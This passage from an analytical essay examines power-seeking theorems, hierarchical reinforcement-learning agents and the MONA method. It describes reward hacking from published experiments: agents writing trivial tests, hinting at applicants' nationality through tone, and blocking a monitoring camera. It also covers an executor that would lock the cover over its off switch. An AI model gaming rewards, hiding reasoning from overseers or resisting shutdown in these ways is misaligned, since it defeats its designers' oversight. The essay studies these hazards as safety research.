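| Upstairs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Downstairs, then left | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Downstairs, then right | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping A and B turns "upstairs" into "downstairs, then left", so going downstairs offers a copy of every lottery available upstairs, plus one more. But the manager goes upstairs if it prefers A to B and downstairs if it prefers B to A, and random goals make these preferences equally likely. The extra subgoal just moves more probability to B, so it helps only managers that would have gone downstairs anyway.

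Tarsney recovers a strict tendency under the stronger condition that the copy lies in the interior of the larger set. Roughly, the agent must be able to improve slightly on any copied lottery, whichever outcomes it prefers. A long list of subgoals doesn't guarantee this general-purpose power, since ten instructions could all make the same outcome a little more likely.

Gathering information fits the framework better. Suppose the manager can order "photograph every shelf" before choosing where to send the robot. It can still ignore the photographs and do what it would have done without them, so photographing the shelves first never shrinks the set of lotteries. Tarsney shows this for free information in general. In a discounted process, though, taking the photographs uses a macro-step, so the information is no longer free.

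### A worked example: finish now or get the key

A robot stands in a lobby. Its manager can choose "finish now", which ends the task in one outcome, or "get the key", after which it can choose any of three other outcomes. The agent receives one reward, when it reaches an outcome. The rewards of the four outcomes are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Let d be the factor by which the delay of getting the key shrinks a reward.

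Getting the key is better if d times the best of the three rewards exceeds the reward for finishing now. A uniform draw falls below any number x between 0 and 1 with probability x. The probability we want is therefore the average of d times the best of the three, and the best of three uniform draws averages 3/4:

P(key is better) = 0.75d

| Agent | Outcomes behind the key | d | P(key is better) |
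|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent, no discounting | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Flat agent, ten primitive steps at 0.95 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Manager, one ten-step option at 0.95 per primitive step | 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Manager, 0.95 per macro-step | 3 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Manager, 0.95 per macro-step, two outcomes removed | 1 | 0.95 | 0.475 |

The flat agent and the manager with semi-Markov discounting get the same result because semi-Markov discounting applies at every primitive step. The jump to 0.71 comes from discounting once per macro-step, and a flat agent with a discount factor of about 0.995 per step would also reach 0.71. The discount rule and the length of a macro-step are therefore more useful than the number of levels for judging whether a real hierarchy is likely to take this kind of detour.

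A manager that discounts per macro-step ignores how long an option lasts. Suppose the designer adds combined subgoals such as "get the key and open door 2". The detour then takes one decision, the same as finishing now, and getting the key is better with probability 0.75 however far away it is. Adding longer options therefore makes the manager more patient, even if the designer didn't intend that.

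More outcomes behind the key raise the probability of choosing the key, but with n outcomes that probability is d · n/(n + 1), which is always below d. At 0.95 per primitive step, d falls below one half once the detour takes 14 steps. For detours of that length or longer, finishing now is the more likely choice, however many outcomes are behind the key.

These figures average over random rewards. The theorems are stricter, covering every possible set of rewards and all the ways of shuffling it. Suppose the four rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. At d = 0.95, the key is better in 18 of them, all those where finishing now doesn't get the 1. At d = 0.60, the key is never better, because even the best reward is discounted to 0.60 and finishing now always gives a reward of at least 0.7. So the claim that most reward functions favor keeping options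 open is false at d = 0.60, even though the key opens three outcomes and finishing opens one. This doesn't contradict Proposition 6.9, which does not apply when the larger set of outcomes arrives later.

The example also depends on the rewards being positive. If they are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, the formula becomes 0.5 + 0.25d, and the key is better with probability 0.65 even after ten primitive steps. An agent that would otherwise end up somewhere bad has a reason to delay and look for something better. So adding a constant to all the rewards can reverse the usual choice, and designers often set that constant without much thought.

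Rewards received before the outcome also count. If the fuel used to get the key reduces the reward by 0.3, the 0.71 drops to 0.41, although the outcomes and their rewards are the same. This is how the assumption of state-based reward fails in practice, and the failure can hide a tendency that we would predict from the count of outcomes.

The last row of the table shows that removing two outcomes from the subgoal space takes the manager from usually fetching the key to usually not fetching it, even though its goals haven't changed. The result is also 0.475 with three outcomes that always carry the same reward, so outcomes only count separately if their rewards can differ.

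### When a subgoal is itself an outcome

Turner and Tadepalli worry less about a procedure that is retargetable over actions than about one that is retargetable over final outcomes. One could argue that this distinction disappears in a hierarchical agent. If each subgoal ends the task in a different outcome and the executor always succeeds, exchanging two subgoals is the same as exchanging two outcomes. Any manager that its designers can redirect from one subgoal to another is then also retargetable over outcomes, and being able to redirect it this way is much of the reason for having a manager.

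The logic is sound, but the example of the key shows that it covers little. The lobby offers two subgoals, one of which is "get the key". Counting each subgoal as one action gives one against one, so there is no tendency in either direction. Counting outcomes, with no discounting, favors the key three to one. The counts differ because having the key is only a stage on the way to an outcome, as is true of every instrumental subgoal. The argument therefore holds for final choices but fails for instrumental subgoals, which are the ones at issue in worries about power-seeking. Recovering the three-to-one count requires counting whole sequences of subgoals by their final outcomes.

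Even for final choices, subgoals must correspond one to one with outcomes. "Take the stairs to the exit" and "take the lift to the exit" are two subgoals with the same outcome, so counting subgoals overstates how many outcomes lie in that direction. The same overcounting is harder to notice when a weak executor ends up on the fourth floor whether it is told to go to the roof or to the fourth floor.

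A perfect match also does not settle how finely to divide the outcomes, the difficulty Dreamland raised. For example, four subgoals that crash the robot in different places may count as four outcomes or as one.

### The dispute over encodings

Critics of the theorems raised this problem early on. One imagined a student who records her every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeler includes the blog in the state, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state. Her possible futures then form a tree that branches equally everywhere, and with independent, identically distributed rewards every state has the same POWER. The model no longer shows a tendency to seek power, even though nothing in the student's life has changed. Participants in the discussion that followed called such a record an action logger.

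A logger would also weaken the result in the key example. Suppose that after "finish now" the manager can still issue one of three orders to an executor that no longer moves, and the log records which order it issued. Finishing now then leads to three distinct states instead of one, so without discounting, the probability that the key is better falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

Turner replied that the agent's architecture and the environment's dynamics determine the encoding, so nobody can choose it freely. The architecture determines what the agent observes and what actions it can take, and the dynamics determine the rest. If death by ghost in Pac-Man were an enormous number of different states, optimal agents would tend to die, but the input the program receives does not distinguish that many states. He added that a true action logger is strange because it keeps recording the agent's choices even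 after something has destroyed the agent, which a security camera can't do.

The critic still objected that a sufficiently detailed physical state may implicitly contain the whole history of actions, since in a deterministic and time-reversible world one can often compute the past from the present. Another reader objected that Turner had only moved the arbitrary choice to the architecture, because a Pac-Man program that lumped everything except the start and the ghost into one state would make survival no more powerful than death. Turner agreed that different architectures give different models, but held that the theory is about the agents people actually build, whose encodings anyone can examine.

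He also conceded that with a log in the state and no restriction on rewards, the tendency does disappear. How strong it is depends on what the agent's goals can refer to. His illustration is an agent that flips pixels in a small image, where flipping the first pixel on the first move "kills" it and freezes the image. Take an image of four pixels and three further moves:

| What the goal can refer to | Possibilities after surviving | Possibilities after dying |
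|---|---|---|
| The final image | 8 | 1 |
| The whole sequence of images | 64 | 1 |
| The sequence of images and moves | 64 | 64 |

A surviving agent can produce 64 different sequences of images but only 8 different final images. A dead agent sees one frozen image, but if histories also include its moves, which no longer have any effect, it too has 64 possible histories, so random goals over such histories give no reason to stay alive.

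Turner's reply is a good one for many hierarchical agents, because designers write down the subgoal space and what the manager observes, so both can be inspected. Language-model orchestrators are a harder case because their input often includes a transcript of their own earlier delegations, which is literally an action log. If every transcript had its own independent reward, the theorems would give no reason to expect one delegation over another while the orchestrator keeps running. Shutdown would still be different, because a transcript that ends early can't branch any further. Thorstad, arguing from the skeptical side, reaches the related conclusion that technical assumptions about a system's architecture may play a major role in whether some power-seeking arguments succeed.

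### Rewards that depend on features

In practice, designers reward a few measurable features, such as whether the software passes its tests or how many parcels arrive, rather than assigning a separate reward to every transcript. Turner has acknowledged that most permutations of such a reward are implausible, because they give nearly identical states very different rewards without following any rule. He therefore extended the theory to rewards that depend only on features, the kind used in the analysis of Montezuma's Revenge.

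One of his examples is a small grid with two final positions to the left of the start and three to the right. Shuffling rewards among positions guarantees only that at least half of the reward functions favor going right. But if reward depends only on the shape drawn on the floor, and the agent finds triangles on the left but circles and stars on the right, then ignoring irrelevant detail makes the tendency stronger. Two of the three shapes are on the right, so at least two-thirds of the ways to assign the weights favor going right.

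It can also make the tendency weaker. If the only feature is whether the agent is alive or dead, there are two weights and one swap, so survival and death are tied, even if the underlying states favor survival a thousand to one.

Sometimes the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose the features are the agent's coordinates, the left path ends at (−1, −1), the right path ends at (1, 1), and the reward is a weighted sum of the two coordinates. The agent goes right if both weights are positive and left if both are negative. Swapping the weights never turns one case into the other. The argument carries over from states to features only if relabeling the states and then reading off their features gives the same result as reading off the features and then relabeling the features.

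Turner applies this reasoning to StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players collect resources and build armies. He considers an agent rewarded in training for a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. He expects the agent to learn to stay alive and hoard any resource with a positive weight, but to throw its resources away if all the weights are negative. Nobody ran this experiment, but the example shows that the prediction depends on which weights designers are likely to choose, and designers seldom reward an agent for having less of everything.

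Making reward depend only on certain features changes the key example more than any of the discount rules did. Suppose two of the three outcomes behind the key are alike in every rewarded feature. The key then opens only two outcomes that can differ in reward, and at a discount of 0.95 per macro-step, fetching it is better with probability 0.63. Now suppose the designer gives a fixed positive reward for finishing the task, however it is finished. All four outcomes are then worth the same, the key only causes delay, and the manager never fetches it at any d below 1. Many real tasks are rewarded this way. If a manager with such a reward does fetch the key, the most likely explanations are that the task required it or that training taught the manager to value something other than the reward its designers wrote down. If the task required it, the key was a necessary subgoal, and fetching it is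 not evidence of convergence.

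## Whether a short-sighted executor limits a far-sighted planner

In a hierarchical agent, only the executor acts on the world, and it may never look more than k steps ahead. One might hope that this keeps the whole agent from having much long-run influence, however far ahead the manager looks. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives this hope some support, suggesting that a myopic agent is more likely to give up power once it has finished using it.

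A manager can plan far beyond its executor's horizon by chaining subgoals, so 20 subgoals of ten steps each make a 200-step plan. The manager's training objective only has to give weight to rewards at step 200, and designers usually choose one that does. The manager in *Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents* (2019) learns from the total reward from the environment. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts the manager's reward per macro-step, which at a rate of 0.95 would leave a reward 20 subgoals away with 36% of its weight.

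Designers often shorten horizons because they want agents to complete longer tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots on up to a billion recorded steps. None of the four standard methods they tried could solve all four tasks, and much larger networks didn't fix the problem. They blame the long horizon, because many of these methods train each value estimate to match another slightly wrong estimate, and the errors add up from one estimate to the next. Their method, which shortens the horizon for both value estimates and behavior, generally did best.

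The extreme case is an executor that looks one step ahead. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves without error, with each model call responsible for a single move. The researchers had divided the task into steps in advance, so no manager was choosing subgoals, but the result shows that a system of short-sighted parts can complete a long task.

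### What the short horizon does limit

A manager can only use subgoals that its executor can reach in time. If the executor has 10 steps per subgoal (k = 10) and the shelf is 14 steps away, "be at the shelf" fails unless the manager can first set a subgoal partway there. It can do this if it can name any spot on the floor, but not if it can name only shelves. Training helps the executor waste fewer steps, but it can't shorten the 14-step distance.

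Designers can also give the executor longer skills. In *HERAKLES* (2025), the executor learns to reach more goals directly, so a goal that once took several orders from the planner may eventually take one. This lets the agent achieve more, but the executor has to act for longer on each order, which may reduce whatever safety came from its short horizon.

An unreliable executor can also distort the manager's choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a manager may learn "strange compensating behavior" when its executor often fails. For example, if the executor drops every other key it picks up, the manager might learn to order two keys for every door, and anyone who saw only the subgoals could mistake this for hoarding.

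A longer chain of subgoals is also more likely to fail. If each subgoal succeeds independently with probability p, all n succeed with probability pⁿ. The last column below assumes that the manager can order each failed subgoal once more and that a failure does no lasting damage.

| Success per subgoal | All 20 succeed | Chain length with even odds | All 20 succeed, one retry each |
|---|---|---|---|
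| 90% | 12% | about 7 | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | about 14 | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | about 69 | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 693 | over 99.99% |

Raising accuracy per step from 95% to 99% lets the executor complete a chain of steps about five times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) likewise argues that small gains in a language model's accuracy per step can produce large gains in the length of task it can finish. The calculation is only a rough guide, since the paper also finds that accuracy per step changes over a long task and that models sometimes correct their own mistakes.

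Better training and checking therefore both weaken this limit a great deal. Meyerson and colleagues sampled several answers for every move and accepted one only when it led every other answer by a set number of votes. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time and all its wrong answers agree, which is the least favorable case. Their formula implies one wrong move in about 96 million if the required lead is four votes. Voting wouldn't help a robot that chooses the right move and then slips on a wet floor. The manager has to notice that kind of failure and recover from it.

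A short-sighted executor doesn't prepare for later subgoals. A robot rewarded for reaching shelf 12 may arrive with an almost empty battery, even if its next order is to go to shelf 40. More training on the same reward won't change this, because arriving with a full battery earns nothing extra. But the manager can order "charge to 80%" first, or ask for "shelf 12 with at least half the battery left". The preparation then happens as an instrumental subgoal. This is better for oversight because the agent's preparations now appear in a list of orders that people can read.

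Finally, the executor gains nothing by resisting an interruption that comes after its horizon. If an engineer will switch the robot off at step 15, an executor that looks ten steps ahead loses no reward it was trying to get. If the engineer does it at step 6, the executor loses at most the reward for the current subgoal. This limit is the most durable of the four, because training removes it only if it changes what the executor is optimizing. The manager, however, stands to lose the rest of the plan. If "lock the cover over the off switch" is an available subgoal and takes eight steps, the executor will carry it out like any other order.

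All of this assumes that the executor is short-sighted, which is easy to get wrong. Many developers now train language-model agents with a separate score for each step, but this does not necessarily make the agents short-sighted. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) notes that most such methods calculate a step's score by adding up the discounted rewards of all the steps after it. An agent trained this way has an incentive to take actions that help it get reward in later steps.

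### MONA

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) try to use short-sightedness as a safety measure against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. They focus on hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then do what the sensor was there to detect.

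MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent picks the action that maximizes its immediate reward plus all the reward it expects later. A MONA agent in state s picks its action a by

π(s) = argmax over actions a of [ rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a) ]

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval of an overseer. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn to take steps that pay off much later, but only when the overseer can see why they would help.

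Farquhar and colleagues state the difference between ordinary and MONA agents as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. When an ordinary agent acts, it has such an incentive over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the immediate result of its action and the rewards attached to it. A MONA agent may still gain from misleading the overseer about its current action, but not from arranging to mislead the overseer later.

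Experiments in three settings compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions. None of the agents was hierarchical, but in two of the settings an early step shaped the conditions for a later one, much as a planner's choice does.

In the coding setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less training reward than the ordinary agent but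 did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

The second language-model setting was about hidden reasoning. The agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on that summary. In the synthetic data, nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. The MONA agent scored roughly that. The ordinary agent scored higher by describing the same finances in a more doubtful tone when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

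Camera Dropbox, the third setting, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole and score twice. An agent that looked one step ahead and had accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. In a neural-network version of the experiment, the released data show that after ordinary training the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. With MONA, these figures were 0% and 99.9%.

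The grid also shows how much MONA depends on approval. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but at some horizons it still performed strongly without cheating. With no approval, it needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent began to cheat only at longer horizons. A designer who knew the length of the shortest hack could set the horizon just below it, but designers usually won't know this.

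MONA can reduce performance because an agent trained with it won't learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's famous move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts thought was a blunder until the game was over. They intend the method for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones, where they think developers can still catch and patch most reward hacking.

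MONA also does not solve every problem. Training still rewards a hack that fits into a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected answer to each test. MONA removes a training incentive for long-range plans, but a model may have picked up such plans in some other way. The researchers also could not prove that short horizons exclude long hacks, because an agent may complete the first half of one by accident. Far-sighted training does not always produce far-sighted behavior, either. In an auction experiment that the researchers left out of the main results, ordinary agents could have earned more by colluding across several auctions, but they settled into the same honest bidding as MONA agents.

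### Later work on MONA

No independent full-scale replication appears to have been published. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) comes closest. Heath used the original team's released data to confirm the contrast between ordinary training and MONA, without repeating the full neural-network runs, and then replaced the perfect approval with approval from a learned classifier. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

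That could mean that imperfect approval is safe but weak. It could equally mean that the agent had learned almost nothing, including how to cheat. Heath acknowledges that the runs were short, lasting at most 3,072 training steps against about a million in the original, and that most used a single random seed.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the ways to address deception in agents. But because sparse rewards make long tasks hard to learn, much of the work on training such agents uses feedback that MONA rules out. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, assigns credit to each action by working backward from the final outcome.

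How much a short horizon hurts performance seems to depend on the task. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026), a language model revised game-playing policies for eight Atari games, with feedback on either a single action or a longer stretch of play. Feedback on longer stretches worked better in four games, including Pong and Breakout, and feedback on single actions worked better in the other four. The comparison didn't include an overseer's approval, so it doesn't measure how much MONA itself reduces performance.

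### Which level is short-sighted

In MONA, the foresight comes from an overseer whom the designers trust, while in a feudal agent it comes from the manager. The executor's reward for reaching a subgoal works rather like the overseer's approval, since a short-sighted learner can learn from it which nearby states are worth reaching. But the manager has usually learned which subgoals to set from the rewards that followed them, and MONA's overseer must not use such rewards.

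Farquhar and colleagues show in two ways why the source of foresight matters. They prove that a one-step agent becomes optimal over the whole task if approval equals the true long-run value of the next state under the best policy. The agent is then as far-sighted as any agent could be, and it will hack a badly specified reward. They also ran a version of the loan experiment in which a frozen copy of the model, no longer learning, read the summary and made the decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The trained model soon learned to hint at nationality through its tone, and the frozen model's decisions followed the hints.

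This is the closest published evidence on a hierarchy with a short-sighted executor. The upstream model completed a two-step hack by using a frozen model that pursued nothing beyond its single decision. The setup still differs from a real hierarchy because the upstream model wrote a summary instead of a subgoal, and there were only two steps.

Nobody appears to have compared the possible arrangements directly, so the comparison below is derived from MONA's objective rather than taken from a published result. It uses a version of Camera Dropbox in which the manager has three subgoals, each taking ten steps: block the camera, push in the first box, and push in the second. As in the original, the reward is 1 for each box pushed into the hole and −0.01 for each step.

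Only the executor is short-sighted; the manager compares whole plans. Pushing in one box earns a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode, while blocking the camera and then pushing in both boxes earns 1.7, so the manager instructs the executor to block the camera. The executor does so even though its own objective includes neither the second box nor the camera.

**Only the manager is short-sighted.** The manager considers only the next macro-step. Blocking the camera gives a reward of −0.1 and pushing in a box gives 0.9, so it orders the executor to push in a box. Suppose the executor gets a reward of 1 for every subgoal it reaches and tries to maximize its total over the episode. If it obeys immediately, the camera ends the episode and its total is 1. If it ignores the order and blocks the camera, it gets no reward for that macro-step, but the manager then orders it to push in each box and its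 total is 2. The executor therefore has a reason to carry out the hack, even though none of the manager's orders mention the camera.

**Both are short-sighted.** The manager orders a box pushed in, and the executor pushes it in. The episode ends as the designers intended.

| Short-sighted level | Manager's first order | What happens first | Boxes in the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor only | Block the camera | The executor blocks the camera | 2 |
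| Manager only | Push in a box | The executor blocks the camera | 2 |
| Both | Push in a box | The executor pushes in a box | 1 |

Making both levels short-sighted worked here because the intended action also gave the highest immediate reward. If the box were behind a locked door, a manager that looked one macro-step ahead would never fetch the key, since fetching it uses up steps and earns no immediate reward. An overseer would have to add approval for fetching the key, which amounts to applying MONA at the manager's level. Subgoals suit this well because a person can judge "get the key" more easily than the ten movements it consists of. The overseer can also withhold approval from "block the camera" because they see no reason why it would help, even if they don't recognize it as a hack.

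The length of a macro-step also matters. If the executor runs for 30 steps and designers reward the manager for everything that happens in that time, the whole hack fits inside one of the manager's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps shorter than the time an agent would need to do something unacceptable. A manager that looks only one order ahead is not short-sighted in any useful sense if each order delegates an afternoon's work. Language-model orchestrators may be in this position, since their subagents can often plan for themselves.

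Approval also has to come from something other than the long-run results. To save human labor, designers might replace the overseer with a network that predicts the agent's total reward. The manager would then formally look only one subgoal ahead, but the network's predictions would give it the same foresight as ordinary training and lead to the same reward hacks.

### Whether the whole agent counts as myopic

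The best argument for calling a hierarchy with a short-sighted executor myopic is that the executor has no reason of its own to acquire or protect anything beyond what the current subgoal requires. It prepares for the long term only when the manager orders it to, and people can inspect or refuse those orders. If a person sets or approves each subgoal, the long-term planning is that person's. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that myopic systems can do parts of a long project, even drafting a long-term plan, while humans stay in the loop.

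However, an agent's influence on the distant future depends on what selects its actions, and in most hierarchies that is a manager trained on long-run reward. A short-sighted executor can still carry out the manager's long-term plan, just as a taxi driver who thinks only about the current fare can take a passenger to every stop of a bank robbery. The power-seeking theorems support this view because they apply to whatever decision procedure chooses among the outcomes, and an obedient executor gives the manager more outcomes to choose from.

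The second argument is stronger whenever the manager was trained over long horizons. The executor's short horizon still helps somewhat, mainly because the executor won't resist interruption or make hidden preparations on its own. This helps keep dangerous plans from starting in the executor, but it does little to limit how far the manager's plans can reach.

A manager trained with MONA might still be far-sighted when it runs. If it searches a world model 20 subgoals ahead before each decision, its foresight comes from that search, and designers would have to limit the search depth as well. A language model used as the manager could also have learned to plan ahead in earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues note that models trained only to predict the next piece of text still write coherent paragraphs.

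Testing the whole agent is therefore safer than inferring its horizon from its parts. One could change a reward well beyond the executor's horizon, for instance by moving a large reward at step 200 from one room to another, and see whether the manager's first subgoal changes. If it does, the agent is planning for step 200, however short-sighted its executor is. If it doesn't, the agent may still be far-sighted, since the same first subgoal could suit both locations, and one would have to repeat the test with other changes.

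## Which subgoals trained reinforcement-learning hierarchies choose

Changing the reward and checking whether the first subgoal changes is also the way to test for convergence. Most experiments on trained hierarchies are designed only to test whether the agent solves its task, but many also show which subgoals the manager picked.

Only a manager trained on task reward alone could show a preference for keeping options open emerging without being built in. Some algorithms find useful subgoals in the layout of an environment before a manager chooses any. Other agents get a reward for keeping options open, so their preference is there by design.

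### Doorways and other bottlenecks

A bottleneck, as Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, use the term, is a state that most successful routes have to pass through. They cite two early methods for finding such states automatically, one by McGovern and Barto from 2001 and one by Menache, Mannor and Shimkin from 2002, called Q-cut. Q-cut turns the agent's experience into a map and looks for the narrowest place in it:

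1. The agent explores and records each move from one state to another.
2. The algorithm draws a graph, with a point for each state and a link for each recorded move.
3. It picks two states and finds the cheapest set of links whose removal would disconnect them.
4. It keeps this cut only if the cut separates two large regions at a low cost.
5. The states at the cut become subgoals, and the agent learns an option for reaching each one.

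Suppose a single doorway cell joins two rooms of 100 cells each. One way to score a cut is to multiply the number of cells on its two sides and divide by the number of links removed. Removing the link between one room and the doorway leaves 100 cells on one side and 101 on the other, which scores 10,100. Cutting off a corner cell removes two links and leaves 1 cell and 200 cells, which scores 100, so the cut at the doorway is much better by this measure.

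If the start and the goal are random cells, about half of all trips cross from one room to the other, and all of those trips use the doorway. Turner and colleagues therefore describe Q-cut as finding convergently instrumental states. But standing in the doorway gives the agent hardly any extra power. The agent can step back into the room at any time, so the doorway's POWER differs from that of the next cell by at most 0.01, according to a bound that Turner and colleagues proved for reversible moves (at a discount factor of 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1). Walking through the doorway also takes nothing from anyone else, unless the agent stops there and blocks it.

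The cut depends only on the building's layout, so it would identify this doorway whatever the task was. Evidence about managers has to come from cases where a manager could have chosen a different subgoal, and in those cases it may well avoid doorways. In Srivastava and Jerath's example, a manager is unsure whether its executor can fit through a narrow doorway but confident that it can reach a nearby hallway junction, so it would pick the junction.

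Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Strict Subgoal Execution*, ran into the same problem with the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot used in many of these experiments. The shortest path led through a narrow corridor beside a wall, where the robot often got stuck. They therefore increased the counted length of each stretch of path in proportion to how often the robot had failed there. With the setting they found best, a stretch where 40% of attempts fail counts as twice its real length. The robot then took detours wherever it could and went through the corridor only when there was no other way, that is, when the bottleneck was a necessary subgoal in the terms used earlier.

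### Managers trained on task reward

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) brought Dayan and Hinton's loop to deep neural networks. The manager in this system picks a direction in a compressed state space that it learns for itself, and the environment's reward is its only learning signal. The executor earns reward for moving the way the manager asked. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, gives the formula:

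r = (1/c) · Σᵢ cos(s(t) − s(t−i), g(t−i)), for i from 1 to c

Here s(t) is the compressed state at step t, g(t−i) is the direction the manager set i steps earlier, and c is the number of earlier steps the formula includes. The cosine is 1 when the state has moved in the direction the manager set, 0 when it has moved at a right angle to that direction, and −1 when it has moved the opposite way.

The manager's update shifts its chosen direction toward the way the state actually moved if the result was better than expected, and away from it if the result was worse. This rule favors resources or open options only if they lead to task reward, so a manager of this kind is a fair subject for a convergence test. The system did significantly better on tasks that need long-term credit assignment and memory, and the test games included Montezuma's Revenge. But directions in a learned space have no labels,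 so someone has to compare a direction with what the agent does next to find out whether it amounts to "get the key".

Even a subgoal that is easy to read can be misleading. In HIRO (Nachum and colleagues, 2018), the manager sets a position or a change in position as the subgoal, which people can plot on a map. *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2024) plots these subgoals for a maze and a block-pushing task, and finds that HIRO's manager had to set distant subgoals to get its executor moving. A subgoal on the far side of a wall might therefore only serve to get the robot to walk up to the wall.

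Luo and colleagues measure how far an executor falls short of a subgoal by dividing its distance from the subgoal when time runs out by its distance at the start. In their example, an executor that starts 10 units away and ends 3 away scores 0.3, which is better than the 0.4 scored by one that starts 5 away and ends 2 away. Anyone counting instrumental subgoals would need a measure like this, because the subgoal the planner sets and the place the agent ends up can support different conclusions.

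Director, which Hafner and colleagues published in 2022, makes goals easier to inspect by using a learned world model to decode them into images. But its manager receives an exploration bonus as well as task reward, so if it directed the agent to unfamiliar places, researchers could not attribute that to the task.

### Keys, and a very impatient manager

Hwang and colleagues' experiments include the clearest case of a trained manager pursuing a series of intermediate aims. In two of their nine tasks, the Ant robot has to collect one or two keys before it goes to the final goal. The manager can choose any point on the map as a subgoal. If the executor reaches it, the manager receives whatever reward the robot collected on the way. If the executor fails, the manager gets nothing for that subgoal and the episode ends, so the manager learns to avoid subgoals the executor can't reach.

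In the two-key task, the manager tried subgoals across the whole map for roughly the first 300,000 steps. By about a million steps, it could send the robot to the first key with a single subgoal. By 1.5 million, it was collecting both keys with two subgoals, and by 3 million it completed the whole task with three. Nobody taught it the sequence in stages, although its observations included whether the robot already held each key.

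The task requires the keys, so fetching them is not evidence about instrumental convergence, even though it resembles the behavior that the thesis predicts. It may be more informative that the seven other systems Hwang and colleagues compared with their own, including HIRO, largely failed on tasks with intermediate objectives. Their own system also failed to learn the two-key task at all when they trained its manager with a standard method. If trained agents often miss an instrumental subgoal that the task requires, there is less reason to expect agents of this size to pick up optional ones.

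The successful manager's discount factor also discourages optional subgoals. Hwang and colleagues set it to 0.4 per macro-step to encourage short paths, so an extra subgoal is worthwhile only if it makes the reward more than 2.5 times as large. In the earlier lobby example, where a key opens three outcomes and finishing immediately gives one, a manager with this discount factor would fetch the key under only 30% of random reward functions, compared with 71% at a discount factor of 0.95. A hierarchy trained this way could solve every task in the paper and still almost never show the tendency that the theorems describe.

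### Risk-averse subgoals

Srivastava and Jerath trained a manager to prefer predictable subgoals. Their method, Stable Subgoal Selection, adds a network that predicts where the executor will be after c steps, given its current state and the subgoal. The network gives a spread of possible end points instead of a single guess, because a small difference in how the robot touches a block can lead to very different results. The manager's reward is then

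r + γΦ(next) − Φ(current), with Φ = −β · (total variance of the predicted end point)

where r is the task reward and β sets how much predictability counts. The manager gains when its next subgoal is more predictable than its last one and loses when it is less predictable. These gains and losses nearly cancel out over an episode, and in theory a bonus of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. It affects which policy the manager finds in a limited amount of training.

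The tests used three standard tasks for the Ant. In Ant Maze, it walks through corridors to a distant goal. In Ant Push, a movable block is in the way, and pushing the block in the wrong direction permanently seals off the goal. In Ant Fall, the robot has to push a block into a gap and cross over it. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal after 5 million steps, averaged over five training runs, with standard errors. HRAC is an earlier method that limits the manager to subgoals reachable within a few steps, and Srivastava and Jerath built their method on it.

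| Task | Stable Subgoal Selection | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4% ± 5.4 | 5.9% ± 5.9 | 0% |
| Ant Push | 18.6% ± 10.7 | 13.4% ± 10.1 | 18.0% ± 18.0 |
| Ant Maze | 82.7% ± 2.4 | 79.0% ± 6.7 | 83.2% ± 3.9 |

Only the Ant Fall result is a clear improvement. In Ant Push, HRAC's standard error is as large as its average, which happens when one run out of five reaches the goal and the other four never do. That one run must have succeeded about 90% of the time. The Ant Push results therefore depend too much on luck to show which method is better.

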